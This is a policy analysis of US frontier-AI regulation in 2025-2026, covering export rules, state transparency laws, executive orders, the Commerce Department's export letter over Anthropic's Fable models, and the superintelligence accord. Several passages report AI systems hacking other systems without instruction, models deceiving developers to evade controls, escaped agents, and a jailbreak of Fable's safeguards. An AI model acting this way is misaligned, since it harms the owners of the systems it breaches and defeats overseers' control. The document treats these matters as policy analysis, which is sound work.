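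BIS sent the White House a final rule on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The rule appears to have been meant to carry out the repeal. The formal repeal came only on 19 November 2026, as part of the rule on remote access to chips.

The delay caused confusion. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to tell exporters that the non-enforcement policy did not cover chips for companies headquartered in China, even when shipped to a third country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* points out that the licence requirement for these chips dated from 2023 and had never lapsed.

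Lawyers also disagreed about the control on model weights. The Commerce Department restricted access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it unlikely that the department had used that control, because BIS had rescinded the Diffusion Rule. GAO's account shows that the rule was still in the regulations. Even so, the department would have looked inconsistent if it had enforced part of a rule it had told everyone to ignore.

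The episode partly supports the argument that early rules are hard to remove, since even an administration that disliked this one took eighteen months to repeal it. However, companies did not have to follow the rule during that time, because an agency can stop enforcing a rule in a day.

Morrison Foerster notes that in the November repeal, BIS deleted the control on model weights but kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing. BIS also kept the worldwide reach of a rule covering advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

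### The Action Plan and what survived

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, was a list of recommendations and changed no law by itself. It warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy at an early stage, encouraged open-source models and told agencies to look for regulations that held AI back. Its approach to exports was very different from the Diffusion Rule's. It aimed to export American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" (quoted in Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026).

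The administration was less hands-off toward China. It kept the licence requirements for advanced chips, although it later loosened them for H200s. In April 2025 it placed new restrictions on some companies' AI chips. In the Action Plan, it called for stronger enforcement against smuggling and for closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment.

Another late Biden measure, the Due Diligence Rule, also survived. BIS published it the day after the Diffusion Rule to stop Chinese companies from having advanced chips made through intermediaries. Miller & Chevalier report that it includes reporting requirements and a know-your-customer form. It mainly concerns chip designers, the factories that make chips and the companies that package and test them, and it doesn't require American developers to report what they are training.

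Voluntary testing also continued. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the government's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements didn't depend on Biden's order, so its revocation left them in place. The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on national security and American competitiveness. The Action Plan then assigned CAISI to test frontier models for national-security risks in partnership with their developers.

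### Whether the duties slowed anyone

There is little sign that the duties of 2023 and 2024 slowed American AI. The main duty companies had to meet was BIS's January 2024 survey. The quarterly reports and customer checks never began. Even if they had, no American developer would have had to wait for the government's answer before training.

American developers also kept building quickly while the order was in force. In 2024 the AI company xAI assembled about 100,000 H100s at its Colossus cluster in Memphis in roughly four months, which made the cluster about large enough that the order required its owner to report it. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all released major new models that year. This doesn't rule out a small delay, since nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the order. But there seems to be no public example of a company that postponed a training run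 or cancelled a cluster because of the reporting duty. The trade associations' comments, where one might expect such examples, mainly concerned hours, deadlines and confidentiality.

An American company could have trained the model underlying DeepSeek's R1 without having to report it, though the Chinese company is sometimes taken as proof that such rules would do America too much harm. DeepSeek trained that model with about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the reporting threshold. It released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order, and R1's quality surprised many Americans.

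A better reply from opponents is that the early duties were light because they were only a beginning. An investor in 2024 might reasonably have worried about the stricter rules that some supporters of reporting hoped for. Those rules never arrived, and any harm from expecting them would not appear in that year's record. This is a fair reason to oppose a licence, or to want Congress to set firm limits on what a reporting agency may do next, but it isn't evidence that reporting itself was expensive.

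The Diffusion Rule could have been much more costly, because it limited sales and restricted where companies could build. The Commerce Department told GAO that dropping it would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule, so there are no results to check that prediction against. Some companies may have changed their plans in the four months before Commerce announced the reversal, but the effect is hard to separate from everything else that moved the market in early 2025.

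### What the government stopped learning

If BIS had finished its reporting rule in time for the April 2025 deadline, it would have received seven rounds of reports by December 2026, covering even models that a company used internally and never released.

It is hard to say how much this would have helped, because little about the 2024 survey is public. Opponents can add that officials could get some of the same information from public sources such as Epoch AI's estimates. But outside researchers can estimate the compute used to train a model only if they know the model exists and have some idea how its developer trained it, and leading companies often keep those details secret.

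CAISI's agreements make up for part of the loss. They let government experts test a model directly, and the experts may learn more about its abilities that way than from a company's written summary. But a developer can decline to sign one, and testing a finished model gives much less warning than a report filed before training starts. The administration later wanted earlier access. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners. Under the abandoned rule, officials would have learned about many training runs months before the model existed.

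## The case for public disclosure under state law

As the federal government abandoned its plan for confidential reports, California, New York and Illinois passed laws that make the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and tell state officials about serious incidents. Developers don't need permission to train or release a model. They post much of what they disclose on their own websites.

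### Why publish

A confidential report helps only if the official who reads it notices what is wrong. Academics, journalists and rival engineers can examine a published report, and an employee who knows that a promised test never took place can recognise a false statement in it. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* calls this approach "trust, but verify" and credits it to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047.

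Disclosure can also turn a voluntary promise into an enforceable one. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) opens with findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. A company facing close competition might quietly skip a test it had promised to run. If the law requires it to follow its published framework, it can be fined for skipping the test.

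Under a disclosure law, legislators don't have to decide in advance which tests every developer should run, and they may learn enough from the disclosures to write better rules later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the result as "information infrastructure" for future policy. According to the Carnegie Endowment, state bills moved from liability towards transparency partly because SB 1047 had been so controversial.

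The weakness of state disclosure laws is that each company writes its own standard. A framework with few firm commitments is easy to follow, so the threat of a fine gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its commitments vague.

### What the three laws require

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois later copied most of it. All three laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

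Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report by the time it releases a model, giving basic facts such as its intended uses. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. California and Illinois, but not New York's amended law, also forbid it to punish safety staff who report serious dangers. In all three states, a large developer must in addition:

- publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects model weights, uses outside evaluators and decides whether to release a model
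- summarise its risk assessments, and their results, in each transparency report
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months

A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

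| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for heavier duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
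| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Additional duties for large developers | None | Ownership statement every two years | Ownership statement every year; annual outside audit |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

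In all three states, a developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act originally differed more from California's law. It covered models that passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026)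 also lets the new office write rules and consider further reporting requirements, which gives New York more room than California to tighten its law without another vote.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* added an outside audit. Each year, an auditor checks whether a large developer has followed the law and its own framework. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. However, the developer chooses the auditor, and the audit doesn't establish whether a model is safe, since a developer could pass by following a weak framework.

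An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also required audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law did not. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than 1 per cent of the $140 million it would cost to rent the Texan company's chips for its six-month run. The fines in the table apply only to large developers. If the Texan company had revenue of $400 million, it would have to report a critical safety incident, but none of the three laws sets a fine for failing to do so.

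A developer can also change its framework at short notice. California gives it 30 days after a significant change to publish the change and the reasons for it. The text appears to let a company drop a promised test on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and explain the change on 31 March. Outsiders might still notice that the test was missing from the transparency report, which the company would have to publish by the model's release on 5 March.

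### What survives of the federal order

Three states have now put the 10^26 figure from Biden's revoked executive order into law. Their version is better drafted in that it counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by pausing a run and resuming it later.

The figure is harder to change than it was under the order, which required the Commerce Department to update it regularly. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them.

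The states did not adopt the order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. A developer would have had to tell BIS about a specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations under the order's interim thresholds, but none of the three state laws covers such a model.

The state laws also don't require companies to disclose who owns which computing clusters. SB 1047 would have placed duties on cluster operators, but SB 53 has none. New York and Illinois come closest by requiring a large developer to file an ownership statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it. It doesn't list chips, data centres or planned training runs.

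The state laws also don't require notice before a training run begins. Suppose the Texan company has revenue of $600 million, trains its model from January to June and releases it nationwide in September. BIS's proposed rule would have required notice before the run started, if the company had planned it early enough. Under the state laws, the company would need a general framework but could wait until September to publish anything about this model. If it used the model internally over the summer, California might learn of it from a risk summary. The summary could also come late, because California lets a developer choose another "reasonable schedule" instead of reporting every three months.

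New York's RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so a company that trained a model in Texas and used it only there might have nothing to file under the Act.

### California's first year

Publication has gone fairly smoothly. Anthropic, for example, published its compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Deciding whether a company has followed its framework is harder. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and interpreted the requirement differently. The attorney general, the only official who can seek fines under SB 53, does not appear to have sued any developer under it.

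The public can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are confidential. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

A more serious problem appeared in 2026, when AI systems carried out hacks that nobody had told them to carry out. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the hack involving OpenAI, and Wiener called the decision to adopt a narrower law than SB 1047 a mistake. The statute's definitions partly explain the gap. Most kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.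 If a model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident would often fall outside the definition. So would the theft of a model's weights, unless it led to death or injury.

Companies should have to report near misses such as a stolen model or an escaped agent, even if that means more paperwork. Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and an AI incident system should collect the same kind of warning. New York and Illinois copied the definition that excludes these cases, so their shorter reporting deadlines won't help with them.

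OpenAI itself asked California in August to expand the safeguards in its AI safety law (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He also announced next steps in November towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These steps would take California beyond disclosure, and Ziosi and colleagues expect the state's choices to affect AI governance well outside its borders (*Trust but Verify*, 2026).

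### Whether Washington will override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, state laws that conflict with it. Congress has so far declined to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried an executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) describes California as the hardest hit, because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016.

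The order did not suspend SB 53, and a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal attempt at preemption since then, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can nullify state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration can still ask a court to strike down a state law on other grounds, such as an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI* treats litigation over Colorado's AI law as the test case. That law began as a measure against discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so a ruling on it might not settle whether a state can require developers to publish safety frameworks.

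Preemption by Congress would be much more secure. In June 2026 the White House was discussing a deal to limit some state AI laws in return for support on children's online safety, but there was no agreed text, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). The draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published that month would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would probably have blocked most of SB 53, though it contained disclosure duties of its own. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

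Supporters of preemption argue that a developer shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules for one model. California and Illinois accept a version of this argument, since both stop cities from writing their own rules for frontier developers. But the argument is weak against the three current state laws, because they share a threshold, a revenue test and most of their definitions. A company can also meet the laws' two incident deadlines by reporting everything within 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the laws are already a de facto national standard. According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market.

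The argument will become stronger if the states' requirements diverge. California's planned standards, New York's rules and Illinois's audits could require developers to do different things. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

Congress could reduce the duplication without overriding state law. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. New York has a similar provision but would still ask for copies of the reports. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole law, but only if the substitute required comparable outside audits.

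By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The three main federal proposals of December would leave stronger state laws in place, while the draft being negotiated in the Senate would override them. Unless Congress or a court acts within weeks, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January 2027.

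## The case for voluntary review backed by case-by-case orders

The three state laws apply the same rules to every developer above a threshold. The Trump administration has preferred to make agreements with the few companies at the frontier and to keep its legal powers in reserve for a company that won't cooperate.

Under voluntary review, officials can meet all the leading developers in one room, and smaller developers have nothing to file. If a new danger appears, officials and developers can change an agreement within weeks, while Congress might need years to change a law. Officials can also test a model themselves instead of relying on the company's own safety framework. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them.

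The companies had their own reasons to volunteer. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported in May 2026 that they saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". Some officials wanted such steps. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* relays an account of three camps inside the administration. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, favoured innovation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on the most powerful models because foreign adversaries might weaponize them. The chief of staff and the treasury secretary wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look.

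The third camp got most of what it wanted. Trump postponed an earlier version of the order in May, and the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order's text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, doesn't mention training compute. The Texan company could use 10^26 operations to train a weather model and stay outside the scheme, while a company that used a tenth as many to train a model expert at hacking might come within it.

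The same officials had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure

The 30 days come before release to partners, so the public may wait longer. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators that might get access to covered models. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, a few weeks' head start lets defenders fix them before attackers can use the same model.

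This concern is much narrower than that of Biden's order. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered model. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the policy focused on cybersecurity and national security, even as the leading companies warned of wider dangers.

Section 3(c) of Trump's order states that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models, so officials can't cite the review scheme as authority for a licence. But it doesn't limit their powers under other laws, and a later section expressly preserves the legal authority of every department. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, its authority over exports, ten days after Trump signed the order.

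### A framework the public can't read

On 4 August the White House presented the finished framework to leading AI companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources, including those cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). These sources say the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national-security risks, but one said nobody had clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. A mix of administration officials conducts the review, rather than a single agency.

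During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment that logs all access and limits which employees can use it. Nolan reads this as a possible restriction on the developer's own staff. If so, the review would limit internal use, which an ordinary release licence does not. It would also discourage companies from volunteering, because one that relied on its newest model for research could lose up to a month's use of it.

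The framework appears to leave out models with downloadable weights. This spares their developers a delay, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. The omission is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights.

Critics with quite different politics objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's. Representative Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge, one whose decisions people could question. In September a group of organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

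The government has a fair case for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train their models to do badly on them. That risk doesn't justify hiding which models qualify, who decides, or how the government picks the partners who get a powerful model before their competitors do.

### Eighteen days in June

The export order concerned two closely related Anthropic models. Mythos 5 is good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. Fable 5 was for the general public and had stronger safeguards.

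Within days of Fable's release, the government learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. The report came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, to whom the letter did not apply.

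The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said it made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company said testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities.

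Anthropic later gave a somewhat less reassuring account, acknowledging by 30 June that the model had in one case produced code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Defensive work also routinely uses such code, so this doesn't settle how dangerous the flaw was.

In a second letter, on 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown notes that the letter gave no exemption for Fable. On 30 June the department withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable became available again the next day.

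By then, Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocks the reported behaviour and passes the request to an older model. It also gave the government earlier access to its models, and agreed to report malicious activity and work with officials on protocols for "future models". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. He said publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

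### The two legal grounds

The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. BIS doesn't have to publish a draft rule or invite comments. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and public rules have often followed. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner.

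One of the letter's two legal grounds was section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence service in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern a factual basis. But the letter also covered an accountant in Toronto, and Canada isn't one of the countries the section covers.

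The letter did not restrict American users, although a Chinese intelligence officer can pretend to be American as easily as Canadian. That weakens the department's case if it argues that the restrictions were needed because such an officer could pose as a Canadian.

The other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls and gives the example of informing a person that a licence is required, which supports the use of a letter. However, the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. BIS listed AI as a candidate in 2018, but no finding about frontier models appears to be public.

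### Whether using a model is an export

Both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers, so the department also had to treat using a model as such a transfer. When the Toronto accountant asks Fable a question, the model's weights stay on the servers and only the answer crosses the border. Under BIS's earlier opinions on cloud services, remote use is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The pending Remote Access Security Act also suggests that its supporters think BIS currently lacks power over remote access.

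To cover foreigners inside the United States, the department needed the deemed-export rule, which applies only if there is a "release". Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design.

Anthropic's foreign staff are in a different position because an engineer who can copy the weights has access to the model itself. Weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, according to both Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein. A licence requirement for those engineers would therefore have had firmer legal support, but Rozenshtein warns that it might keep out some of the people best able to fix the problem.

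The government's best argument is based on what the model produces. The EAR define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and those items include some software and equipment for cyberattacks. Suppose a foreign intelligence officer asks for help breaking into a power company and the model gives it. The answer has gone abroad, and it may count as controlled technology. If the safeguards don't reliably stop such answers, and the AI company can't tell the officer from its other users, blocking all foreigners is the only quick way to stop the export.

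Harvard Law Review answers that the letter named the two models rather than a class of outputs, and did not identify the controlled items that the outputs would help someone develop or use. A dangerous output that nobody has requested yet also looks more like potential access than a release.

The government could also point to distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving access to the model looks a little like handing it over. But the EAR already treat a similar case differently. Their deemed-export rule doesn't cover the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

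Another possible defence for Anthropic was that the EAR exempt widely distributed software. This argument seems stronger for models that anyone can download than for Fable, because Anthropic had never given the public a copy of Fable, though millions of people had used it.

The department had a respectable case for controlling who handled the weights but a weak one for cutting off ordinary customers. The ban on foreign customers forced Anthropic to turn the models off.

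### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It said that Fable was integral to its platform and that the directive went beyond what the ECRA allows (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction.

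A customer in this position has a difficult case to make in court. The ECRA exempts export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people usually rely on to challenge an agency. Legion therefore had to argue that officials had exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, because showing that they had misjudged the danger would not have been enough.

Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Anthropic never sued over the letter. The court therefore did not decide whether using a model is an export, and the department can make the same claim again.

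Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in the EAR category for items it hasn't yet classified, and state which technical features concern it. Other developers would then know in advance which models might need a licence. BIS would still have to explain why remote use counts as an export.

### Whether the order did any good

The order's defenders can point out that within three weeks of the letter, Anthropic had blocked the reported technique and was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* offers a sympathetic reading, in which officials used the wrong instrument for a contested safety intervention because export control was the only one immediately available. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused a reasonable request, the episode illustrates why a government that relies on voluntary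 agreements needs some power in reserve.

Critics reply that the order harmed the wrong people. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that it hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the testers had asked the model only what "normal defenders would ask". Anthropic warned that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything, because every safeguard in use has some weakness.

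The treatment of other models counts against the government. Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. If those models could do the same things, an attacker could have switched to one of them on 13 June, and the order added little security. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and Hegseth celebrated the export order by recalling that decision. This doesn't prove that the order was a punishment, but the letter gave no specific details of the danger, so outsiders had little evidence to rule that out.

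Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. It said in a statement that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

### Staged releases and the September accord

OpenAI limited its next release without a public order. On 26 June, the day Commerce partly relaxed the controls on Mythos, OpenAI said it was offering GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had shown officials the model's capabilities beforehand and told them who the partners were. It called this a "short-term step" and expected to release the model more widely within weeks. OpenAI had a much easier time than Anthropic, because delaying a launch is less disruptive than withdrawing a product customers already depend on.

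On 29 September the administration secured a broader agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should have:

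- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes problems

Under the accord, companies should also make sure their models don't break into other systems, as models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently done during testing. It thus covers more dangers than the June order, and it applies during training, but it creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

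The Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the work. It started in October on a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents, warning that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have such a body, FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. But FINRA works under a federal statute and a federal regulator, and an AI version without either could do little to a company that chose to leave.

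The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the task force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by that date.

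These dates are much earlier than anything in the pending federal bills, and Illinois's compulsory audits don't start until 2028. But the auditors may arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to check, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that they have no deadline to finish. State law could give the promises some legal force indirectly, because a signatory that wrote the accord's controls into the framework it publishes under California law would have to follow them or risk a fine.

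### Whether release now needs approval

The day after the export order, Transformer wrote that a company now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. Hashim and colleagues implied the same in December by likening the MONITOR Act's licences to the administration's reviews.

No law requires this permission. Anthropic released Fable without a licence, and the department acted only afterwards. A developer can skip the 30-day review without breaking any rule, and the review appears not to cover downloadable models.

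The claim is more accurate for the leading closed developers once officials object. HSF Kramer argues that the threat of a sudden export order makes it risky to stay out of the review. Taking part doesn't guarantee that a developer will avoid an order, since Anthropic had given officials a preview of the model before its release. Anthropic is the most exposed, because its commitments extend to future models and Lutnick can try to reimpose the licence if the company breaks them. Anthropic and OpenAI had also both filed confidentially to go public, which gave them a strong reason to avoid a long fight with the government.

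Under a formal licensing law, a developer would at least know the standard and the deadline, and could appeal a refusal. Now it has to negotiate without a public standard to hold officials to. But the evidence that developers need government approval in practice comes mainly from two companies in one month, and neither tested what would happen if a developer refused and went to court.

The threat also depends on foreign users. A company that could verify nationality could keep serving Americans after receiving such a letter. If the Texan company trained an expert hacking model and let only its American staff use it, the same letter would require no change.

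## Whether existing federal law can bind a domestic developer

To reach a company whose users are all American, a president would need a law that applies to purely domestic business. The main candidate is the Defense Production Act (DPA). When AI executives asked for more oversight in September, President Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). He also said that the DPA and existing national-security laws already let the government rein in AI. Experts warned that nobody had tested those laws on frontier models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

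Whether Trump is right depends on the duty being imposed on developers. The Defense Production Act (DPA) gives officials a good basis for asking developers about their chips, a doubtful basis for demanding safety-test results every quarter, and almost no basis for requiring a license.

### What section 705 lets officials ask

BIS relied on section 705 of the DPA for its 2024 survey and for the quarterly reports it proposed later that year. The section, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president require reports and record-keeping from "any person as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforce or administer the Act. It also covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

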